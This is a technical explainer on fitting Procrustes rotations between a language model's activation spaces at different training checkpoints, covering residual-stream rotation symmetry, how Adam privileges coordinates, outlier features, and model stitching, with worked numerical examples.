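# Aligning a model's activation spaces between training checkpoints: Procrustes maps and model stitching

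## Why can two checkpoints of one model not be compared coordinate by coordinate?

Researchers study how a neural network changes during training by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, and comparing them. Running two checkpoints on the same text and comparing their internal numbers one by one can be badly misleading, because the checkpoints may hold the same information in different coordinates. Similarly, two plans of a town give the same street different grid references if north points a different way on each. Aligning activation spaces means fitting a mathematical map between the two sets of coordinates before comparing them.

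### Checkpoints and activations

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step.

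Few developers publish more than a handful of checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. They saved the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the end of training. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

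These models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector of d numbers called the residual stream, where d is the model's width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. The smallest Pythia model has six layers and a width of 512, so between layers its whole working state for a token is 512 numbers.

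Running a checkpoint on n tokens and recording the stream after one layer gives an activation matrix with n rows and d columns. Call it X_A for the earlier checkpoint and X_B for the later. Row 17 of both matrices belongs to the same token in the same text. It is tempting to assume that column 17 of both belongs to the same something as well, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. (Real models depart from this somewhat. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally blames the optimizer for giving individual axes more significance than the theory allows.)

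The coordinates do not necessarily rotate during training. Training from checkpoint A to checkpoint B starts with A's coordinates and changes the weights in small steps. However, the training objective does not directly penalize changing those coordinates.

### Directions, and the tools that depend on them

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes internally, often describe a property of the input as a direction in the d-dimensional activation space. They expect the activation vector to extend further along that direction when the property is present. Such a direction is called a feature, and three common tools rely on features.

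A probe predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b separates the two groups, where x is the activation vector. The score depends only on the component of x along w.

A steering vector is added to the residual stream while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. The usual method computes it by taking the mean activation over texts with some property and subtracting the mean over texts without it.

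The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the corresponding directions. Explained variance measures how accurately the decoder rebuilds the vectors. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean vector, and a negative value is worse than that.

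All three consist of numbers that are meaningful only in the coordinates in which they were fitted. Suppose a model has width 2, and at checkpoint A its activations are (2, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The probe w = (1, 0) scores them 2 and 0. If training then rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, every point (x, y) moves to (−y, x). Harmful requests are now at (−1, 2) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), as far apart as before, but the old probe scores both −1. Rotating the probe by the same 90 degrees, to (0, 1), restores the scores of 2 and 0. This works for any rotation in any number of dimensions, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged.

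### A dictionary that stopped working

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran the experiment on one run of the smallest Pythia model, comparing step 3,000, when the model has seen about 2% of its training text, with step 143,000. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 3 of one checkpoint, where its explained variance was 0.907. On the other checkpoint, the same autoencoder's explained variance was −0.86, meaning its squared error was nearly twice that of always predicting the mean.

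McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, using the Procrustes method, and applied the same autoencoder again without retraining it. Explained variance rose to 0.73, so most of the apparent loss came from a difference in coordinates rather than from features missing in one checkpoint. Something other than a rotation must account for the rest, because the remaining error is still about three times the autoencoder's error on the checkpoint it was trained on. These results come from one layer of one very small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other layers or models.

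A probe can still work after the direction it reads has rotated. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models that developers had trained further from those bases. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. On the prompt set that supplied the training examples, the probes' AUC (the chance of scoring a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is still 0.82 at 35 degrees. Rotations can be larger. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the direction that distinguished two groups of tasks before reinforcement learning had an average cosine of roughly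 0.45 with its counterpart afterwards, an angle of about 63 degrees.

### What a map can tell apart

Suppose a direction marks some behaviour at step 3,000 but no longer works at step 143,000. The later model may have stopped representing the behaviour, or it may still represent it in the same way but in rotated coordinates. The representation may also be where the alignment map would put it, but the layers after it may respond differently, so that a steering vector no longer has its old effect.

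Researchers can separate the first two cases with a map between the spaces, provided that they fit it on ordinary text and not on the examples they mean to test. They apply the map to the old direction and test the result on the later checkpoint. If it works, the information survived and turned with the rest of the space. If it fails, a probe trained from scratch on the later checkpoint helps to show whether the information has gone or has moved relative to the rest of the space. The map can't identify the third case, because fitting it, unlike steering, doesn't involve running the layers above.

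| What happened between A and B | Old probe, carried through the map | New probe, trained on B | Old steering vector, carried through the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representation is gone | fails | fails | no clear prediction |
| It turned with the rest of the space | works | works | works |
| It moved relative to the rest | fails | works | loses much of its effect |
| It turned with the rest, but later layers use it differently | works | works | has a different effect |

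The entries are the results expected in clean cases, and real results fall in between. A failure in the second column can also mean that the activations changed in a way that a rotation cannot capture.

### Present, usable, computed the same way

Behind the table are three questions that the literature often runs together.

1. Is the same information present in both checkpoints?
2. Can the later layers of one checkpoint use the other's activations?
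3. Do both checkpoints compute the information, and act on it, in the same way?

The first is the easiest to test but still easy to get wrong. A working probe shows only that a property can be predicted from the activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a wide enough layer that merely expands its input in a rich, nonlinear way lets a probe recover almost any smooth property, including ones the model does not organise itself around. A probe can also miss a property that the model does represent linearly, because too many features share the space. It may also detect something other than what its label suggests. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming wording. A probe like that could keep working from one checkpoint to the next because the wording signal persisted.

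Whether a direction can be used to steer a model depends on the rest of the network. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that best changes the model's behaviour. When the study transferred both kinds of direction between models from three families, probes kept most of their performance, while steering vectors kept less of their effect in most pairs. These were different models rather than checkpoints of one run, but the same gap between reading a direction and using it applies. A steering vector in the wrong coordinates can still change the output. McCann added three steering vectors from one Pythia-70m model to separately trained copies, without a map, and they disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. A change in output therefore doesn't prove that the direction still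 means what it did.

Stitching is a more direct test of usability. It joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other and checks how well the combined network performs. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argue for stitching over probes and similarity scores, partly because the result has a plain meaning, such as a loss of three points of accuracy from the swap.

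The third question is about mechanism, and success on the first two does not answer it. Suppose the earlier checkpoint recognises harmful requests by a few alarming words and the later one by what the request asks for. The two would agree on most prompts. Both might write nearly the same value along the same direction, and the upper layers of either could use the other's activations. The difference would show only on prompts where the two methods give different answers, or in experiments that disable individual components and measure the effect. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, makes the related point that networks can have seemingly similar activations but different outputs, or the reverse.

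### Earlier attempts to align a space with its past

Stitching came first, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which tested whether the differences between separately trained image classifiers were "genuine or just apparent". Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower layers of other networks to the upper layers of AlexNet, which on its own mislabels 43% of test images. Joined directly, the hybrids mislabelled more than 99%. When the lower layers came from a network trained on the same images, adding a small fitted linear layer at the join reduced the error to 46% at the fourth layer and 50% at the fifth. Most of the incompatibility was therefore only apparent, but some was genuine, especially in the higher layers. When the lower layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error at the fifth layer was 65%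 even with the fitted layer.

The closest version of the checkpoint problem comes from historical linguistics. To measure how word meanings drift, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, learned a vector for every word from each decade's texts, over two centuries and four languages. Each decade's space can have an arbitrary orientation. This doesn't affect the similarities between words within a decade, but it makes comparing the vectors for "broadcast" in 1900 and 1990 meaningless. They therefore fitted the rotation that best aligned each decade with the next. They could then measure a word's change in meaning by the distance between its two vectors, which picked out real cases such as "gay". *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) applies the same method to Sinhala across centuries, fitting the rotation on 210 chosen anchor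 words.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared every layer of an image classifier at many points during training with its final state. Their correlation measure ignores any affine change of coordinates, including rotation, stretching and shearing. Layers near the input reached their final form first and higher layers later, except at the very top.

Linguists also found a good deal of noise in their measurements of how word meanings change. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) shuffled the texts among the decades, so that no word could have changed its meaning from one decade to the next, and repeated the analysis. They still measured change. They also reproduced one of Hamilton and colleagues' proposed laws, that frequent words change more slowly. The correlation between frequency and change was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled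 one. They traced this pattern mainly to the way the method compresses word counts into short vectors, so it is not evidence against alignment itself.

*Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) avoided rotation by training a single space for all decades, with a separate vector for each word in each decade. The gap between measured change in the real corpus and in a shuffled one, which they used to estimate true change, grew from 0.033 to 0.059. Removing alignment noise probably accounts for most of this increase. Sharing one space also gives every vector more data to learn from, which could widen the gap by itself, but the same switch added only 0.005 for count-based vectors, which never needed aligning.

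One source of such noise is words whose meaning has shifted. A least-squares rotation is fitted to every word, including these, which makes it less accurate for the others. In *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons* (2019), an ordinary Procrustes fit between the 1900s and the 1990s matched "car" with "cab" and "driver" with "stepped", though neither "car" nor "driver" had changed its meaning. Likewise, if training between two checkpoints has changed how the model represents some of the tokens used to fit the map, the map will be slightly wrong for the rest, and features that never changed will appear to have moved.

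## Can the residual stream be rotated without changing the model?

Fitting a rotation between two checkpoints makes sense only if rotating the residual stream doesn't by itself change what the model does. For a transformer, a few lines of algebra prove that it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that training ever rotates the stream or that every orientation is equally likely, and the usual training algorithm in fact treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

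### The derivation

Let x be the residual stream at one token position, written as a row vector with d entries, and let R be any orthogonal d × d matrix, so that RRᵀ = RᵀR = I. Four kinds of matrix read from or write to the stream. Ignoring normalisation for now, we replace each of them as follows.

| Matrix | What it does | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| W_E, the embedding | turns a token into the first stream vector | W_E R |
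| W_in, in every layer | reads from the stream | Rᵀ W_in |
| W_out, in every layer | writes to the stream | W_out R |
| W_U, the unembedding | turns the last stream vector into a score for each possible next token | Rᵀ W_U |

Now follow a token through the altered model.

1. The embedding used to produce x. It now produces xR.
2. A layer used to compute x W_in. It now computes (xR)(Rᵀ W_in), which equals x W_in because RRᵀ = I. The inside of the layer therefore receives the same numbers as before and arrives at the same internal result, h. Attention also reads the stream at earlier token positions, but R has turned those vectors too, and it cancels in the same way.
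3. The layer used to add h W_out to the stream. It now adds h W_out R, so the new stream is xR + h W_out R = (x + h W_out)R, which is the old stream times R.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer. At the end, the unembedding computes (xR)(Rᵀ W_U) = x W_U, and the scores are the same as before.

A bias that a layer adds to the stream also needs multiplying by R, as do position vectors in models that have them.

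For example, take a stream of width 2 and the rotation that moves (x, y) to (−y, x). Suppose the stream is (3, 4), and a layer reads 3 from the first coordinate and responds by adding (0, 2), giving (3, 6). In the altered model, the stream is (−4, 3). The layer now reads 3 from the second coordinate and adds (−2, 0). The result is (−6, 3), which is (3, 6) rotated.

The argument so far works for any invertible matrix R, with R⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. Normalisation restricts R to rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform change of scale.

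### What normalisation adds

Modern transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. The simpler method, RMSNorm, divides x by the root mean square of its entries, which equals the length of x divided by √d. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result: RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R. The earlier derivation therefore still holds.

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step depends on the axes. With gains of 1 and 3, a feature along the second coordinate is scaled three times as much as one along the first. But the gains act just before a reading matrix, so you can multiply row i of that matrix by gain i and set all the gains to 1 without changing what the model computes. The rotated reading matrix is then Rᵀ diag(g) W_in, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains.

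The older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of x's d entries from each entry. This multiplies x by M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the column of d ones, and so removes the part of x that lies along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1). A typical rotation moves that direction, so LayerNorm would then remove the wrong part. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem in its proof of the full theorem. It multiplies the embedding and every writing matrix by M, so that each vector entering the stream already has mean zero. Sums of such vectors also have mean zero, so the subtraction has no effect, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm plus gains and offsets that fold into the neighbouring matrices.

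In a LayerNorm model, no layer can use the component of the residual stream along (1, 1, ..., 1), because LayerNorm removes it from each layer's input. A probe or fitted map that works on the raw stream still picks it up. Subtracting each vector's mean from its entries before comparing checkpoints avoids counting differences that cannot affect the model.

The symmetry has practical uses. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model so that the least important directions line up with particular coordinates, then delete those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on the tasks they tested. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that no coordinates are unusually large, which lets them run with 4-bit numbers.

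### One rotation for every layer

Step 3 works only because both terms of the sum contain the same R. If the embedding used one rotation and a layer wrote with another, the sum of their outputs would not be a rotated version of the original stream. A model could have a different rotation at each layer only if each skip connection had an extra matrix to convert between them, which an ordinary transformer lacks.

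Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this on a randomly initialised transformer of about 1 million parameters, measuring the largest change in its predicted next-token probabilities. One shared rotation caused essentially no change, or a very small one if the model used LayerNorm without the corrections above. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed the predictions significantly. When Anthropic applied random shared rotations to a trained 200-million-parameter model, its test loss of about 3.02 rose by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds, so rounding error has little effect on the symmetry.

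This gives researchers a way to check a fitted map. If checkpoints A and B differed only by this symmetry, a single R would carry A's activations to B's at every layer. If the best rotation at layer 2 is clearly different from the best one at layer 5, training has changed more than the orientation. (Directions that the activations hardly use are an exception, because there the data don't determine the rotation.)

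Other parts of the network have different symmetries. A feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so one can reorder the neurons but not rotate them. An attention head's queries and keys, the vectors it compares, can rotate together without affecting the stream.

### Does training turn the stream?

Every rotated copy of a model has the same loss, so the loss is constant along the path that a rotation traces through the space of weights, and the gradient is perpendicular to that path. A stream of width 512 can turn in 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 independent planes, and the gradient is perpendicular to the direction in weight space that corresponds to each of them. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives this result for symmetries in general. It applies to each step of ordinary gradient descent as well as to gradient flow, the idealised version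 with infinitely small steps. It also applies to every batch of text separately, because rotated copies have equal losses on any batch, so the randomness of the batches doesn't push the weights along the symmetry either.

The coordinates can still rotate during training under this condition. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) shows that, for a two-layer network with a rotation symmetry, the condition means the angular momenta of the weight vectors sum to zero in every plane. The same is true of the residual stream if each row of a writing matrix and each column of a reading matrix is treated as a particle in d-dimensional space. But a body with zero total angular momentum can still turn by changing its shape, which is how a cat dropped upside down lands on its feet.

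Two weight vectors in a plane, a and b, each of length 1, are enough to show this. The squared length of a times its rate of turning, plus the same product for b, must always equal zero.

1. a turns by +10 degrees and b by −10.
2. b grows to length 3 without turning.
3. a turns by −18 degrees and b by +2. These cancel because 1 × 18 = 9 × 2.
4. b shrinks back to length 1.

Both vectors have now turned by −8 degrees overall. Their lengths and the angle between them are the same as at the start, so the pair has only rotated, although no step had any net angular momentum.

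If multiplying a group of weights by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, the length of that group's weight vector stays constant under gradient flow. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) explains this by analogy with conservation laws in physics. A rotation symmetry also restricts how the weights can move at each moment, but it does not keep a corresponding orientation constant. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) likewise argues that the link between symmetries and conserved quantities is "more nuanced" than earlier accounts suggested.

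The zero-sum condition covers all the weight vectors, including the embeddings of tokens that almost never occur. But researchers fit the map to activations on ordinary text, so common tokens influence it far more. The fitted rotation could therefore differ from the identity even if the weights had no net rotation.

By this argument, plain gradient descent rotates the residual stream only as a by-product of changes that lower the loss. How much it rotates has to be measured.

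### How Adam depends on the axes

Language models are seldom trained with plain gradient descent. Adam and its variant AdamW are still the dominant optimizers, according to *MUON+* (2026). For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, then takes a step proportional to m/√v. A weight whose gradients are consistently small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are consistently large.

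This makes the step depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 4. On the first step each average contains only one gradient, so m/√v is 1 for both, and Adam moves the weights downhill along (1, 1). If one axis pointed along the gradient, the gradient would be (5, 0) and the step would follow it, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent takes the same step either way.

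Adam's step along (1, 1) can also have a component that the gradient lacks. Suppose the loss is constant along (4, −3). This direction is perpendicular to the gradient (3, 4), since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, but not to Adam's step, since 4 − 3 = 1. Adam can therefore move weights along a symmetry, so the zero-sum condition on angular momentum no longer applies.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the problem to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, which does not commute with rotation. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on batches of data, rotating or reflecting the starting weights rotates or reflects the whole training run in the same way. The same is true of a version of Adam with one step size shared by all the weights. With standard Adam, it is true in general only for rotations or reflections that reorder the axes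 or flip their signs.

Singh tested this by training pairs of small transformers on modular addition. The two models in each pair initially computed exactly the same function, but their queries and keys were rotated relative to each other in each attention head. Under Adam, their outputs differed from the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than the outputs of two copies that differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million. By the end of training, the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which differed by 56%. Under SGD, the rotated pairs differed no more than the slightly perturbed ones. The experiment used rotations inside attention heads, not of the residual stream, but the argument about squaring applies to both.

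Two checkpoints that differ only by a rotation therefore compute the same function, but they may become different models with further training. Even removing the rotation afterwards may not undo the difference. Singh aligned pairs of Adam-trained models with a Procrustes rotation and averaged their weights, but the loss was still 0.052 nats higher than the average loss of the two models in each pair. For pairs trained with the rotation-equivariant optimizers, averaging the weights did not increase the loss.

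Rotating the weights more thoroughly can slow Adam down. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, applied Adam to a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in randomly rotated coordinates. Training was 16% slower when the rotation mixed weights from the entire network, but not significantly slower when it mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron. Rotating the residual stream is much milder than mixing the whole network, because it mixes only weights that enter the same neuron or leave the same neuron. So Adam's updates can depend on the stream's axes even if Adam doesn't need those particular axes to train well.

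### Outlier coordinates

The clearest sign of a privileged basis is that a few coordinates of the stream have much larger values than the rest. Researchers had previously reported values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. In a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280, Anthropic found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. This would be surprising if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would contribute only about 1/√1,280, or 3%, of its size to any one coordinate.

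Anthropic measured the effect by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few entries are extreme. A vector of width d with a single dominant entry has a kurtosis of about d. Randomly oriented features should give a value near 3. The actual values were far higher, and rotating the same activations at random brought them down to almost exactly 3. (The converse doesn't hold: a kurtosis of 3 is compatible with some kinds of privileged basis.)

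Anthropic then tested whether LayerNorm caused the extreme values by replacing it with an RMSNorm that had only a single gain. The extreme values remained or became slightly worse. Rounding was another possible cause, because adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, and keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. To test this, Anthropic trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers.

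In one model, all layers used the same rotation. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the activations were as heavy-tailed as before once rotated back into the coordinates of the layers' weights. In the other model, each layer had its own rotation, and the extreme values nearly disappeared everywhere. Both models trained as well as the original. The outliers therefore seem to arise because many layers' weights share a set of axes, not because of any advantage in how the stream stores information. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, since it works in those axes, but Anthropic did not test it directly.

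In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with different optimizers and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also divides by the root of the squared gradients), and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so it may not have learned enough to develop outliers. A much smaller experiment makes this unlikely. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, SGD with momentum reached the same loss as Adam after about 16 times as many steps. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) stayed near 0, while Adam's passed 100.

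Kaul and colleagues also kept Adam but changed its axes by multiplying the gradients by orthogonal matrices before Adam scaled them. Together with a change to attention that dealt with a separate problem at the first token, this reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with SGD, which replaced the whole optimizer.

The strength of the effect depends on the optimizer settings. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grew less when the learning rate was lower or when the small constant that Adam adds to √v was larger. A larger constant makes step sizes differ less between weights, which brings Adam closer to plain gradient descent.

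Adam may not be the only cause. Developers now use the Muon optimizer for large models such as Kimi and GLM, and if the weights are rotated, Muon's updates rotate with them. Yet in the ablations for *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), a 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and still had 361 with Muon alone. It fell to nearly zero only when the developers also replaced the separate gains with a single one and added a learned matrix after the embedding. The separate gains plausibly contribute, since each is a trainable number attached to one axis. Folding them into the weights makes it possible to rotate the finished model's stream without changing its outputs, but it doesn't make training symmetric under rotation. Developers who use Muon also often keep Adam for the embedding and unembedding, which write to and read from the stream, as Gong and colleagues note.

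### Do individual axes carry meaning?

A coordinate can be large without representing anything in particular. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026) asked whether individual coordinates respond to particular kinds of input more than random directions do. They ran 12 language models on 627 sentences and compared Pythia-160M with each of the others. For every coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. They repeated this after rotating one of the models at random. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not affect the correlations.

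Randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. The rotated score is a baseline, since the best match among hundreds of coordinates will usually show some correlation even after a random rotation. The relevant result is therefore the gap of 0.021 between the two averages.

The original axes also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than random axes did, by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. But when de Varda and colleagues searched for a rotation that would line up single coordinates with these properties, one rotation for all the tasks did far better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. Most of the structure related to these properties therefore lies in directions other than the original axes.

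The axes become more meaningful during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different random seeds at 29 checkpoints, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The gap between original and random axes averaged 0.003 at step 0, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at step 143,000. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000. They suggest that a coordinate of the stream may take on the behaviour of a few feed-forward neurons that write strongly to it, and that Adam's separate step sizes may help concentrate those connections. They did not test this explanation.

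### How good an approximation is "no privileged basis"?

The claim that the residual stream has no preferred basis is exactly true of what a transformer can compute, once the normalisation is folded into the weights. It is also fairly accurate about where models represent linguistic properties, given how little a random rotation reduced the matches. It is badly wrong about the sizes of the coordinates in models trained with Adam, where kurtosis can be in the hundreds or thousands instead of 3.

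A rotation is therefore a reasonable first map to fit between checkpoints, but a comparison that ignores rotation will miss some real changes. Suppose that between A and B, training gathers a feature from many coordinates into one without changing the distances between activations. A fitted rotation would absorb this change completely, but the change would still matter to anyone who studies single coordinates, continues training with Adam, or compresses the model. Kaul and colleagues found that simple 4-bit rounding of the weights raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.7 to 191,477. For their own 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers, it rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

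Comparing the raw coordinates as well takes almost no extra work. Outlier coordinates are especially useful for this because, within a given model, the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input. If the same coordinates are outliers in both checkpoints, the space as a whole has probably not rotated, although the hundreds of ordinary coordinates could still have rotated among themselves.

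## How is the best rotation found, and what do its numbers mean?

Fitting a rotation between two checkpoints means finding the orthogonal matrix R that brings X_A R as close as possible to X_B. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Because R is orthogonal, it can't stretch the activations. Peter Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966, for use in factor analysis. It takes only one standard matrix decomposition, but the resulting numbers are easy to misread.

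### Schönemann's solution

"Close" here means that ‖X_A R − X_B‖², the sum of squared differences over all tokens and coordinates, is small. The procedure has four steps.

1. Subtract from every column of X_A its mean, and do the same for X_B.
2. Compute the d × d matrix M = X_AᵀX_B. Its entry in row i and column j is large if coordinate i at A and coordinate j at B rise and fall together across tokens.
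3. Take the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... ≥ σ_d ≥ 0.
4. Set R = UVᵀ.

The first step is to subtract each cloud's mean from its points, which removes any shift between the clouds. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) proves that the best combination of a rotation and a shift always carries A's mean to B's mean. With n points in each cloud, a map that misses B's mean by a distance m adds nm² to the squared error. Mapping a new activation vector means subtracting A's mean, multiplying by R and adding B's mean. A steering vector is a difference between two mean activations, so the shift cancels and mapping it requires only R.

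To see why R = UVᵀ is best, expand the squared error:

‖X_A R − X_B‖² = ‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so R appears only in the last term, and the task is to make tr(RᵀM) as large as possible. Substitute UΣVᵀ for M. Moving a factor from the end of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀRᵀU. This equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + ... + σ_d z_dd. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which means R = UVᵀ. The maximum is tr(Σ), and the error that remains is

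‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2 tr(Σ).

Dividing this by ‖X_B‖² and subtracting the result from 1 gives the explained variance.

UVᵀ sometimes includes a reflection, in which case its determinant is −1. The symmetry of the residual stream allows reflections, so there is usually no reason to exclude them. If a pure rotation is needed instead, flipping the sign of the last column of U before multiplying gives the best one, as Lawrence and colleagues prove. The flip lowers the trace by 2σ_d and so raises the squared error by 4σ_d. The choice hardly matters in a residual stream with hundreds of dimensions, because the smallest singular value is normally tiny.

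The overall scale of the activations may also change between checkpoints, and the transformer's symmetry allows this. The best rotation R stays the same, and the best scale factor is c = tr(Σ)/‖X_A‖². The explained variance is then tr(Σ)²/(‖X_A‖²‖X_B‖²). Crosilla notes in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* that the error of this scaled fit, as a share of the target's total squared length, is the same whether one fits A to B or B to A. Without the scale factor, the share generally depends on the direction.

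### An example with four tokens

Suppose the model has width 2, and at checkpoint A four tokens have the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training then doubles each activation's second coordinate and rotates the result by 30 degrees.

| Token | At A | At B | A's vector after the fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.73, 1) | (1.73, 1) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−1.73, −1) | (−1.73, −1) |
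| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1.73) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, −1.73) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Both sets of vectors already have mean zero. The matrix M has rows (6.93, 4) and (−2, 3.46). In its decomposition, U is the identity, the singular values are 8 and 4, and Vᵀ has rows (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). R therefore equals Vᵀ, a turn of exactly 30 degrees, so the method recovers the rotation despite the stretch.

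The total squared lengths are ‖X_A‖² = 10 and ‖X_B‖² = 16, so the remaining error is 10 + 16 − 2 × 12 = 2. This error comes from tokens 3 and 4 in the table, which point in the right direction but are each too short by 1.

| Map from A to B | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no map) | 5.2 | 67% |
| Rotation | 2 | 87.5% |
| Rotation and scale factor | 1.6 | 90% |
| Affine map | 0 | 100% |

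The best scale factor is 12/10 = 1.2, a compromise that makes the first axis too long and leaves the second too short. The affine map doubles the second axis before turning, so its perfect score doesn't show that the shape has changed. When fitted in the other direction, from B to A, the plain rotation scores only 80%, because the same error of 2 is now divided by 10 instead of 16, while the scaled rotation still scores 90%.

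A map that fits better is not necessarily more useful. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (*When Embedding Models Meet*, 2025) took seven models that turn text into vectors for search, and used each model's query vectors to search documents encoded by another. Without a map, this failed almost completely. An unrestricted linear map always fits the training sample at least as well as a rotation, but the rotation generally gave better search results, especially when the query model was the stronger of the two. Maystre and colleagues suggest that the linear map destroyed useful structure in the stronger model's space.

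### When will a rotation fit well?

Rotations preserve the dot product of every pair of vectors, so if a rotation fits perfectly, the dot product of any two tokens' vectors must be the same at both checkpoints. Maystre and colleagues proved an approximate converse. Let δ² be the average squared change in the dot product over all pairs of tokens. After the best rotation, the average squared distance between a token's two vectors is at most √(2d) × δ.

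In the four-token example, only the dot products of tokens 3 and 4 with themselves and each other change, going from ±1 to ±4. These are 4 of the 16 ordered pairs, so δ² = 4 × 9/16 = 2.25 and δ = 1.5. The bound is √4 × 1.5 = 3, while the actual average is 2/4 = 0.5.

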